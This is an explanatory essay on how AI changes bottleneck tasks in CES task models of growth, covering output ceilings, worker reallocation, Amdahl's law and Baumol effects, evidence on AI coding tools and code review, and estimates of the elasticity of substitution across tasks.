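AI can change which tasks are the weak links without automating any of them. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models AI tools that change which tasks people can do with their existing skills. Workers then move between tasks in response to wages. In the model, aggregate productivity is particularly sensitive to thinly staffed tasks, which become bottlenecks, while wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks.

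In the CES formula, a thinly staffed task can sharply limit output. Suppose that two tasks have equal weights, σ is 0.5, and each worker produces one unit of a task. With nine workers in one task and one in the other, output is 1.8. A tool that makes the nine workers 10 percent more productive raises output by only about 1 percent. A tool that lets one of the nine do the other task instead raises output to 3.2, an increase of 78 percent. An AI tool that helps few workers can therefore raise output more than one that helps many, if it lets workers move into an understaffed task.

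## Why output stays bounded until the last task is automated

In the two-task example at σ = 0.5, output could never exceed 2, however productive machines became at task A. Output in an economy with thousands of tasks also has a limit, as long as σ is below one and some tasks stay as they are. That limit depends on σ, the share of the economy that machines take over, and whether displaced workers move to other tasks.

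### The ceiling when nothing else changes

To derive the ceiling, Jones and Tonetti sort tasks into two groups. Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks in group A, while the output of group B stays the same. The CES formula then has two terms:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = α_A × Y_A^((σ−1)/σ) + α_B × Y_B^((σ−1)/σ)

When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so A's term shrinks to zero as Y_A grows without limit. What remains is Y = α_B^(σ/(σ−1)) × Y_B, which is finite. Nobody can observe the weight α_B directly, but national accounts do show what buyers spend on each group. Before automation, B's share of total cost equals α_B × (Y_B/Y)^((σ−1)/σ). If A's cost share is s and B's is 1 − s, dividing new output by old output gives

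Output gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With s at one half and σ at 0.5, the gain is a factor of 2, as in the two-task example.

For a small cost share s, the proportional gain is roughly s × σ/(1−σ). Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3, 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and 6 percent at σ = 0.75. In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones gave the 2 percent figure as a general consequence of weak links, but the gain equals the cost share only when σ = 0.5.

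Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. They assume it accounts for half of labor income, or a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, they report that infinite productivity in all of this work would raise GDP by about 18 percent (the exact figure is closer to 19). At σ = 0.5 the gain would be 50 percent, and at σ = 0.75 GDP would more than triple.

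Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar number from the published version of Jones's article. In that version, AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up 50 percent of inputs instead of a third, and GDP rises by 19 percent. With that share, the formula gives 19 percent only if σ is about 0.2. At σ = 0.3 it gives 35 percent. Nearly identical GDP figures can therefore come from quite different assumptions.

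As in the two-task example, output can come close to the ceiling even when productivity is finite. At σ = 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive tasks would raise GDP by 14 percent, and a tenfold increase would bring GDP within a fraction of a percentage point of the ceiling.

### When displaced workers move

Holding everything else fixed is reasonable for software, which is a small part of the economy, but much less so for cognitive work, because it means that everyone who used to do that work stays idle. Suppose instead that they all move to the remaining human tasks and are as productive there as the people already doing them. Labor in those tasks then doubles, and at σ = 0.3 GDP rises by 48 percent instead of 19. If the capital used in the other tasks also doubled, GDP would rise by 138 percent.

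The effect of reallocation is easiest to see in an economy where people do every task at first and all tasks are alike. Machines then become infinitely productive at a fraction a of the tasks. If the displaced workers do nothing, the earlier formula applies with s = a. If they spread themselves evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1−a) times as much labor as before, which multiplies output by the same factor again:

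Output gain with reallocation = (1/(1−a))^(σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1−a) = (1/(1−a))^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0, workers idle | σ = 0, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

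The figures are growth factors for output, so 1 means no growth. When machines take over 90 percent of tasks and σ is 0.3, output grows by a factor of 27 if workers move to the remaining tasks and 2.7 if they don't. At that stage, moving workers raises output more than increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 without moving them.

Many statements about weak links don't specify whether workers freed by automation stay idle or move to the remaining tasks. Jones claimed in a talk that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. At σ = 0.3, with equal links, output would rise by a factor of 2.3 if the workers from those 17 links stayed idle and by a factor of 15 if they moved to the other three. "Modest" fits only the first case, and only loosely.

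Most of the gains also come near the end of automation. At σ = 0.3 with reallocation, automating the first half of tasks multiplies output by 2.7. Automating the next 40 percent of tasks multiplies it by 10, and the next 9 percent by 27. This is consistent with Jones's conclusion that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

The formula also works when tasks differ in size, if a is the automated tasks' share of the wage bill rather than their share of the task list. These shares can differ. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks that use the most labor, partly because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines and vice versa. Automating 10 percent of tasks then frees more than 10 percent of workers.

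How far workers move in practice is uncertain. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) build a task model with σ = 0.5 in which people displaced from cognitive occupations must search for other jobs, and a software engineer can't easily become an electrician. In their most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent below their path without AI, wages elsewhere are 34 percent above theirs, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

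A wage gap that large gives people a strong reason to switch, yet many in the scenario still haven't. The model may overstate how well those who do switch fare, because they earn the full wage of their new occupation immediately, with no loss for skills they can no longer use. Over a few years, the gain from automation probably lies between the results of the two formulas. Over decades, as new workers choose their training, the formula with reallocation is the better guide.

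### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists derived one entry in the table long before economists applied it to AI. In 1967, Gene Amdahl considered a program of which a fraction p can run on many processors at once, while the rest has to run step by step. With N processors, the program runs faster by a factor of

1/((1−p) + p/N)

If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel, the speedup from using N processors approaches 1/(1−p) as N grows. When p is 90 percent, ten processors make the program 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, but no number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast.

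Amdahl's limit is the Leontief case (σ = 0) with reallocation. Suppose a person needs ten hours to write a report and spends nine of them on steps that AI can do instantly. Each report still needs every step, but the person can now spend the nine freed hours on the step that AI can't do. They finish a report every hour, so output rises tenfold. If a different person did that step and nobody could help, output wouldn't rise.

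*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work with AI agents. The agents correspond to processors, and the novel part of a job, which needs human thought, corresponds to the sequential part of the program. The paper also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which says that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the same ones sooner. Similarly, a team with many AI agents might do far more routine analysis for each new idea.

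The value of that additional analysis depends on σ. At σ = 0 it has no value, and Amdahl's limit holds. At σ = 0.3, with 90 percent of tasks automated, a shift toward the cheap tasks raises the limit from 10 to 27. Applying Amdahl's law to a whole economy therefore assumes that people will want tasks in the same proportions even after most have become nearly free.

### How spending moves to the slow tasks

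The ceilings so far compare an economy before and after automation. In between, output grows at the average of the tasks' growth rates, weighted by their cost shares. When σ is below one, spending shifts from fast-growing tasks to slow-growing ones, so the fast tasks get less weight in the average and output growth slows.

Suppose two tasks start with equal cost shares, σ is 0.5, and their outputs grow at 10 percent and 1 percent a year, continuously compounded. Total output grows at 5.5 percent at first. After ten years, the fast task's cost share has fallen from 50 to 29 percent, and total growth is 3.6 percent. After twenty years, total growth is 2.3 percent. After fifty, the fast task's output is still growing at 10 percent a year, but its cost share is only about 1 percent, so total growth is 1.1 percent.

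Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described in 1967 how sectors with rapid productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones expand. If people do both tasks and can move between them, the shift takes longer. In the example, if the two rates applied to output per worker, the cost shares would change half as fast, but growth would still end up at 1 percent.

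Aghion and colleagues add automation to this mechanism. In their model of goods production, machines do a fraction β of the tasks, and capital K and labor L spread evenly over their own tasks. In terms of σ, output is

Y = A × [β^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here A is the general level of technology. If β stays fixed below one while capital keeps accumulating, the first term inside the brackets vanishes, and output approaches

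A × (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)) × L

This contains the same reallocation factor as before. A one-time increase in automation raises the level of output, by a great deal if β is already high, but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. Output per worker can then keep growing only as fast as A, so it stops growing if A is constant. When σ is below one, labor is the scarce factor as long as people do any fixed share of the tasks, so growth doesn't explode.

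The formula also implies that automation makes labor more productive and capital less productive. Automating a task frees workers for the remaining ones but spreads the existing machines over more tasks. Automation therefore raises output only if each automated task already has more capital than each human task has labor.

Growth can continue if β keeps rising. Suppose firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year and A is constant. The effective supply of labor then grows at a steady rate, equal to that fraction divided by 1 − σ. At σ = 0.3, automating 1.4 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces 2 percent growth. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines eventually do nearly all tasks, yet capital earns only about a third of income. Workers earn the rest from a shrinking set of tasks, because those tasks are essential and expensive.

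### What changes when machines can do everything

Once machines can do every task, the labor term disappears from the production function, and output becomes Y = AK. Economists call this an AK model. Doubling the machines now doubles output, including the output of goods from which people build more machines, so there is no scarce human input to slow the process down. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the growth rate is then

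Growth rate = g + (investment rate × A) − depreciation rate

where g is the growth rate of A. Suppose the economy invests 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year, and produces 0.4 units of output per unit of capital. If A grows at 2 percent, output grows at 5 percent. When A has doubled, after about 35 years, output grows at 13 percent, and when it has doubled again, at 29 percent. Without any improvement in A, growth would hold steady at 3 percent. Full automation therefore makes sustained growth possible through investment alone, and continuing technical progress makes it explosive.

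Growiec (2021) models an economy going through this change in *Automation, Partial and Full*. A product needs two complementary tasks (Growiec calls them sub-tasks), and machines and people are substitutes within each. Under partial automation, only people can do the second task. Under full automation, machines can do it too, though their advantage is smaller than in the first.

The table shows a small example of this model with σ = 0.5 and equal weights. There are two workers, and each can produce one unit of either task. A machine can also produce one unit of task A, but at task B it produces nothing under partial automation and a quarter of a unit under full automation. The wage is the output an additional worker would add.

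| Machines | Output, partial | Wage, partial | Labor's share, partial | Output, full | Wage, full | Labor's share, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.67 | 0.89 | 67% | 2.67 | 0.89 | 67% |
| 10 | 3.33 | 1.39 | 83% | 4 | 0.89 | 44% |
| 100 | 3.92 | 1.92 | 98% | 24 | 0.89 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 3.99 | 1.99 | 99.8% | 224 | 0.89 | 0.8% |

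With fewer than two machines, people still do some of task A. Each new machine lets them shift toward task B, so the two tasks stay in balance, and machines and people are perfect substitutes in the economy as a whole. Labor's share of income falls and the wage stays flat. Once there are two machines, both workers are doing task B and no one is left to move from task A. Machines and people then become complements, and both the wage and labor's share rise.

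Under partial automation this continues forever. Output approaches 4, the figure in the earlier table for half the tasks at σ = 0.5, and labor's share approaches 100 percent. Full automation follows the same path until there are four machines. Task B is by then four times as valuable as task A, so it is worth using machines on it even though they do it badly. From then on, machines and people are substitutes again, output grows in step with the number of machines, and labor's share falls toward zero.

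Output, wages and income shares don't jump at the moment of full automation, and someone who observed them only up to four machines couldn't tell which economy they were in. A rising labor share is therefore poor evidence that human work will remain essential. The flat wage after full automation depends on the assumption that machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task. Where they are only close substitutes, Growiec finds that wages keep rising, though more slowly than output.

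Machines in the example don't need to be good at the last task to start doing it. If each machine produced only a hundredth of a unit of task B, machines would start doing it once there were 20 of them. With a lower σ of 0.3, they would start once there were about 8, because the price of the scarce task rises faster. Stronger complementarity therefore lowers the ceiling on output under partial automation but raises the gain from automating the last task.

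Growiec's historical examples fit the model only loosely. Kodak, which automated parts of photography, employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while Instagram started with a team of fifteen and sold for over $1 billion two years later. The bookseller Borders adopted electronic inventory and invoicing but lost out to Amazon, which Growiec describes as delivering books without human input, although Amazon employs a very large number of warehouse workers. These cases show new firms needing less labor for some services, but they don't show full automation.

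Even a fully automated economy could have weak links. Aghion and colleagues note that computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face physical limits on their efficiency. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about land and natural resources, which AI can't create. If an essential input is in fixed supply and can't be used more efficiently, it caps output as labor did before full automation. A task that machines do inefficiently is a smaller problem, since people can build more machines for it.

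### Three long-run cases

Jones and Tonetti distinguish three ways automation could end. They differ only in how productive machines eventually become relative to people at the tasks hardest to automate.

If 5 percent of tasks always need people, infinite productivity at the other 95 percent raises output by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or 3.6 at σ = 0.3, according to Jones and Tonetti. This formula assumes that workers don't change tasks, but in their model they do. With that reallocation, the factor would be 72 for an economy that starts with people doing every task. Output is finite in both cases, and growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

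Their examples of such tasks include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. They suggest that people will do these for at least several decades, which is a weaker claim than saying machines will never do them. A task that machines take over in 2090 limits output until then, but it doesn't belong in this case.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) sets out the conditions under which a bottleneck task would never be automated. It uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, in which a task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of the task or the value of an additional unit of it does too. If computing power eventually stops growing, people can keep such a task simply because automating it would take too much computing power. If computing power grows without limit,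 any finite requirement can eventually be met, so people keep the task only if no amount of computing could automate it.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is automated by some finite date if machines have even a slight ability at the hardest task and that ability improves along with their ability at the others. As the other tasks become cheap, wages rise until a machine costs less than a worker even at the hardest task. Production then takes the AK form with steadily improving capital, and growth becomes explosive. Growiec accordingly argues that a shortage of human work can cause permanent stagnation only if there is a firm limit to what machines can do in at least one essential task.

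**The human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, because machines can never do the last task.** Growiec describes one way this could happen, in which firms repeatedly divide a human task into smaller pieces and automate some of them. Output has a ceiling at any given date, but at σ = 0.3 with reallocation, that ceiling rises 27-fold each time the human share of tasks falls by a factor of ten, so it has no upper limit over time.

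Growth in this third case depends on how fast the list of human tasks shrinks relative to how fast the cost shares of the automated ones fall. Jones and Tonetti constructed examples in which growth stays finite and others in which it explodes. The distribution of income is just as sensitive to the details. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, where automation proceeds at a fixed pace, labor keeps about two thirds of income. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn from data and improve about as fast at newly automated tasks as at those they already do. When returns to data don't diminish too quickly, that economy also approaches full automation without reaching it, but capital's share of income approaches 100 percent.

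## What partial automation has done to software output

Software is the best-documented current case of partial automation. AI writes a large share of new code, while people still decide what to build, check much of the code and choose when to ship it. Programmers' tools keep a dated record of most of these steps. Developers save their work in small bundles called commits. When a feature or fix is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the change and merge it into the shared code. The team periodically packages that code as a release for users.

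### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers through these stages. It combines public activity on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code, with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have used AI that the data didn't record.

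The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a whole task and return a pull request. The last column, calculated from the figures for interactive agents, shows how much output at each stage fell relative to the stage before.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Change relative to previous stage |
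|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | – |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | −66% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | −27% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | −21% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | −24% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | −4% |

The paper reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. The 180 percent is the sum of three figures for commits, including one for autonomous agents. The 30 percent is the sum of only two, because autonomous agents can't publish releases themselves. Without autonomous agents, commits rose by 145 percent, so the gap between commits and releases is somewhat smaller on a like-for-like basis but still very large.

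Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate all of these gains. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23 percent, but it may itself save time. Busy periods are therefore unlikely to explain a gain of 109 percent.

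The release figures are less reliable. They cover only the roughly one in eight adopters of agents who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29 percent among users of Claude Code, but hardly at all among users of GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex.

### What the losses imply about substitution

Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a CES function of the previous stage's output and the effort that goes into the current one. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, so they fit the model to the autocomplete figures and get an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25. At that value, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5 percent if effort at the later stages stayed the same. Interactive agents raised releases by twice that much, which is possible in this model only if they also helped with later stages. Consistent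 with this, the paper finds larger gains in files, commits and pull requests than code-writing alone would produce.

The estimate of σ depends heavily on the drop between lines and files, however. A low σ means that most of the gain disappears immediately after the automated stage, and the largest loss in the data does occur there. But AI tends to write wordier code, which would produce the same loss without any weak link. The paper argues in response that developers accept or reject each autocomplete suggestion, though they may well accept wordy ones. If the calculation starts from files instead of lines, a σ of 1, which implies no ceiling, fits the remaining four stages about as well as 0.25. The figures are good evidence that gains shrink on the way to a release, but weak evidence about how low σ is.

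Some of the other apparent losses may come from how output is counted. Counts of projects and releases can understate the gain in output, just as counts of lines overstate it. A developer who opens 65 percent more pull requests on the same project has done more work, even though the number of projects hasn't changed. A team that ships every two weeks publishes 26 releases a year, no matter how much each one contains.

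### Where work waits

A shortage of reviewers probably explains only a small part of the shrinkage. Developers open a pull request before their colleagues review it, so such a shortage should mainly reduce what happens afterward. For interactive agents, releases per line of code fell by 86 percent. On a log scale, more than half of that fall came at the step from lines of code to files, and only about a sixth came after the pull request.

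Autocomplete raised pull requests by 11 percent and releases by 10 percent. Interactive agents raised pull requests by 65 percent but releases by only 20 percent. This is what one would expect if reviewers could handle the modest increase from autocomplete but not the much larger one from agents.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing data from inside 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised lines of code by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. The number of resolved issues, which are tasks that a team has finished and put into use, didn't increase significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Issues didn't become larger either, according to a machine-learning estimate of their length, so a fixed release schedule can't explain this result.

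The two studies are compatible. If the gain in pull requests shrank as much as it did on GitHub, a 23 percent increase would become about 7 percent, which is within the range that Chen and Stratton leave open. In their data, reviews also took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news report on the study, puts the increase in review time at 49 percent and reports that requests for revision nearly doubled. The increase in revisions suggests that both the quality and the volume of the code are part of the problem.

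Practitioners' accounts support the same conclusion, though the evidence is weaker. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Forty-five percent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47 percent said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote.

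### A firm that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, the tenth month after the order.

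AI probably accounts for only part of the doubling. The main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI increased a developer's pull requests by about 50%. The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Review came under pressure because the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. In response, the firm had people review a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89 to 68 percent, and had an AI tool review a larger share, up from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of pull requests with a review comment written by a person fell from 39 to 21 percent.

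These shares imply that the number of pull requests with a written human review rose only about 1.7-fold. If the firm had kept reviewing the same share of changes this way, and reviewers had worked at the same pace, its output could have grown only that much. Instead, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Human review was a weak link under the firm's old rules, and the firm got around it by relaxing those rules.

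The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with fixes than with new features. If human review had been catching many serious errors that AI review missed, reverts should have become more common, so the lack of a rise is evidence that some of the old review was unnecessary.

Reverts are a crude measure, however, because they record only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to undo, usually soon afterward. A security flaw or a confusing design can stay in the code for years, and the researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the code was to maintain. They also couldn't measure what the additional features were worth to customers. The firm was also a favorable case, since it had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. In repositories created before 2022, the gain from AI was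 only about 12 percent and not statistically significant.

### More apps, but not more use

Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four online marketplaces and found that monthly additions rose in three. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New browser extensions for Chrome rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. Google Play's monthly total had been falling for years but recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000. Additions to SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

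Use of new apps did not keep pace with their number. In the three stores with usage data, each month's new apps together attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier groups had. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025.

The researchers go too far in concluding that the additional apps didn't help people find something better suited to them. If the share of new apps with at least ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 percent, the number of such apps still rises as long as the total number of new apps grows by more than half. On Apple's store, the monthly number of new apps had at least doubled by April 2026. Users may be dividing the same amount of attention among more apps that they like, a benefit that ratings and downloads would not capture.

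Flat usage can also occur without a weak link in production. When code is easier to produce, people build things that weren't worth building before, and many of these will have few users. Even good apps compete for limited screen time and top places in search results. App stores also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which employers can have their staff use. Flat downloads are therefore a reason to doubt that more apps mean proportionally more value, but they are weak evidence about whether human review or testing is holding software back.

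### Delay or lasting limit

A delay between writing code and releasing it could explain part of the gap. In the GitHub data, releases rose gradually after adoption. But the estimates cover weeks 21 to 30, so waiting time alone would explain the gap only if code typically took more than about five months to ship. At the company with the doubling target, nine out of ten pull requests with a written human review were finished within about 114 hours, or just under five days, even when delays were at their worst.

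Organizations can take much longer to adapt than a single code change takes to pass review. He and colleagues estimate that developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and doubled only after about nine months of use. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers who adopted industrial AI had more unfinished goods on hand and lower productivity at first, but saw gains later. A backlog of unfinished work could therefore reflect either a temporary adjustment or a permanent shortage.

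If the review backlog is only a delay, waiting times should return to normal while firms keep their old standards. That hadn't happened at the company He and colleagues studied. Nine out of ten changes with a written human review were finished within about 63 hours before the surge, 114 hours at its peak, and about 73 hours later. The improvement from the peak came only while the firm sent a much smaller share of changes through such review. This favors a real shortage of reviewers over a delay, at least through April 2026.

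Whether the shortage lasts depends on how well AI can review code. A firm could test this by randomly assigning comparable changes to human or AI review and counting outages, security flaws and repair costs over the next year or two. If the results were equally good, firms could drop human review. If the AI-reviewed code did worse, even with newer models, review would be a lasting weak link. App stores could also show a random selection of new apps to more people, which would help separate poor apps from good ones that nobody had found.

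If better tools are taking over the later stages, they should also narrow the gap between gains in code and gains in releases. The gap had not narrowed by early 2026. Autocomplete's gain in releases was 28 percent as large as its gain in commits, compared with 19 percent for interactive agents. The comparison is rough because the two groups of developers adopted their tools three years apart. Agents still raised releases by more than autocomplete in absolute terms. A rising ratio among users of newer agents would be a sign that the later stages are limiting releases less.

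## Estimates of substitution across tasks

The software data leave the value of σ uncertain, and economists have the same difficulty elsewhere. Very few have tried to measure substitution across tasks directly. Most values of σ in growth models come from related quantities, such as how readily firms substitute capital for labor.

### Tasks have no prices

A direct estimate of substitution between two tasks would need their relative price, the amount of each that firms use, and a change in that price unrelated to firms' demand for either task. Firms rarely record the prices and quantities of tasks. A car plant has records of what it pays its workers and what its robots cost, but it doesn't buy inspections at a posted price, and the same employee may inspect doors in the morning and order parts in the afternoon. Even counting tasks is hard. In *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), the slides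 for a January talk, Jones and Tonetti describe asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 150 tasks for each industry and label them as automated or not, but the resulting list has no prices or quantities.

The estimate of σ also depends on how finely one divides the work into tasks. Suppose a firm has to meet clients and write contracts. If "visit the client" and "call the client by video" are separate tasks, they are close substitutes, and the average σ is fairly high. If both are ways of doing one task, "meet the client", the choice between them happens within that task, and σ measures only substitution between meetings and contracts, which is much harder. Jones and Tonetti define tasks in the second way, so a low σ partly results from their definition.

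Dividing work into narrower tasks can also lower σ. When bread becomes cheaper to make, a bakery can sell more bread and less cake, so making bread and making cake look like substitutes. But each requires both mixing and baking, and extra mixing can't replace baking. An estimate of σ for a few broad groups of tasks therefore may not apply to the thousands of narrow tasks in an occupational database.

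Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, show how the definition of a task affects estimation. A lecture with slides uses both capital and labor, but projecting the slides needs only capital, and giving personal feedback needs only labor. If economists divide tasks this narrowly, they can reasonably assume that either a machine or a person does each one. With data only on total capital and labor, they can't separate substitution within tasks from substitution across them.

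### The capital-labor elasticity as an upper bound

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the ratio of capital to labor that firms choose is

K/L = (w/r)^σ × (T_K/T_L)

Here w is the wage and r is the rental price of capital. T_K and T_L measure how many tasks capital and labor do, with more weight on tasks that take more capital or labor to complete. The exponent σ gives the full response to wages only if no tasks move between labor and capital. When tasks shift to machines, T_K/T_L rises, which is why the capital-labor elasticity is an upper bound on σ.

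Even a small shift can matter. Suppose machines and people each do half of all tasks, the tasks cost about the same, and σ is 0.3. Suppose also that a 1 percent rise in wages moves 0.05 percent of all tasks to machines. Machines then do 0.1 percent more tasks than before and people do 0.1 percent fewer, which adds 0.2 percent to the capital-labor ratio. An economist would measure an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3.

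Jones and Tonetti cite Gechert and colleagues (2022), who argue for a mean of 0.3 in a meta-analysis; Oberfield and Raval (2021), who estimate values between 0.5 and 0.7; and Young (2025), who finds about 0.4 to 0.5. Bontadini and colleagues get 0.54 from nine industries in twelve countries. These estimates may be more consistent than they seem. Firms can move more tasks to machines over a decade than over a year, so estimates based on longer periods should lie further above σ, the elasticity of substitution across tasks.

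The estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite put upper bounds on σ but don't determine its value. Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in their March draft, and both values are compatible with most of those estimates. But if Gechert and colleagues' estimate of 0.3 is right, σ should be lower than 0.3.

The bound also depends on substitution being easier within tasks than across them. Bontadini and colleagues consider a case where every task uses the same mix of capital and labor. The economy's capital-labor elasticity then equals the elasticity within tasks, regardless of the elasticity across tasks. If a dentist can only partly replace time with better drills, and all other work is similar, economists would measure an elasticity of perhaps 0.5 whether σ across tasks was 0.1 or 3. The bound is therefore more convincing for machines that take over whole tasks than for tools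 that workers use to do them.

The amount by which the measured elasticity exceeds σ also varies with the technology. Restrepo and coauthors (2025) explain that substitution between workers and machines depends on which tasks each does comparatively well. In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) add that training or fine-tuning an AI system for a task is a fixed cost, so a large firm may automate a task that a small firm leaves to people. In *Robots and Wage Polarization*, Adachi (2024) finds that robots replace production workers more easily than capital goods in general do. An economist who studied only robots, or only AI in large firms, could therefore find a high elasticity even if tasks were strong complements.

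Jones and Tonetti's growth accounting provides a rough check on high values of σ. They estimate that about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks in US private business were automated each year. When σ is below one, this automation raises measured labor productivity, and the increase is larger at higher values of σ. The rest of productivity growth must come from people getting better at their tasks or from general improvements in technology. According to the January slides, this remainder is at most 0.2 percent a year at σ = 0.25, −0.9 percent at 0.5 and −4.3 percent at 0.75.

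A σ of 0.75 looks too high, because it implies that people and general technology together got more than 4 percent worse every year for seven decades, which is hard to believe. The result depends on the automation rate, which comes from the chatbot's lists. If the true rate were half as large, people and general technology together would have improved by 0.7 percent a year at σ = 0.5 but still worsened by about 1 percent a year at σ = 0.75.

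### Humlum's estimate

*Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2021) comes closer to a direct measurement. It uses Danish records from 1995 to 2015 that link workers to firms, and sorts workers by occupation into production workers, tech workers (such as engineers and skilled technicians) and everyone else. Each group stands for one kind of task. Humlum estimates that σ between these kinds of task is 0.49, and knows of no earlier estimate of this kind, mainly because few countries record employees' tasks in enough detail.

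At that value, if production workers' wages rise by 10 percent relative to tech workers' wages, firms reduce their relative employment of production workers by about 5 percent. A simple comparison of wages and employment wouldn't reveal this response, because a firm whose tech workers become more productive may pay them more and hire more of them. Humlum therefore uses the previous year's wages and hiring to predict current wages. Past choices can't reflect productivity changes that firms didn't foresee, so the predicted part of wages should be unrelated to them. The estimate can be wrong if firms foresee the changes, for instance because they have already planned a reorganization.

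Humlum's estimate of σ, 0.49, doesn't come from robot adoption. Humlum separately compares firms that bought robots with similar firms that didn't, and finds that adopters' spending on production workers fell by about 20 percent while their spending on tech workers rose by about 30 percent. Humlum then uses these changes to estimate how robots affect each group's productivity, holding σ at 0.49.

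The three groups are also broad. Welders and assemblers are both production workers, so the estimate can't show whether a factory can make up for too little welding with more assembly. The model imposes the same σ between every pair of groups, and between workers and materials. If technicians take over some production tasks when production workers become expensive, the estimate exceeds σ for the same reason that the capital-labor elasticity does.

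Many papers use a σ of about 0.5, but repeated citation hasn't made the value more certain. For their January baseline, Jones and Tonetti cited a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, along with Young. Acemoglu and Restrepo's value comes from Humlum, and Young's is an elasticity between capital and labor. These citations therefore lead to only one estimate of substitution between tasks, which covers one country and three groups of workers. That estimate is a reasonable starting point for broad kinds of work over a few years.

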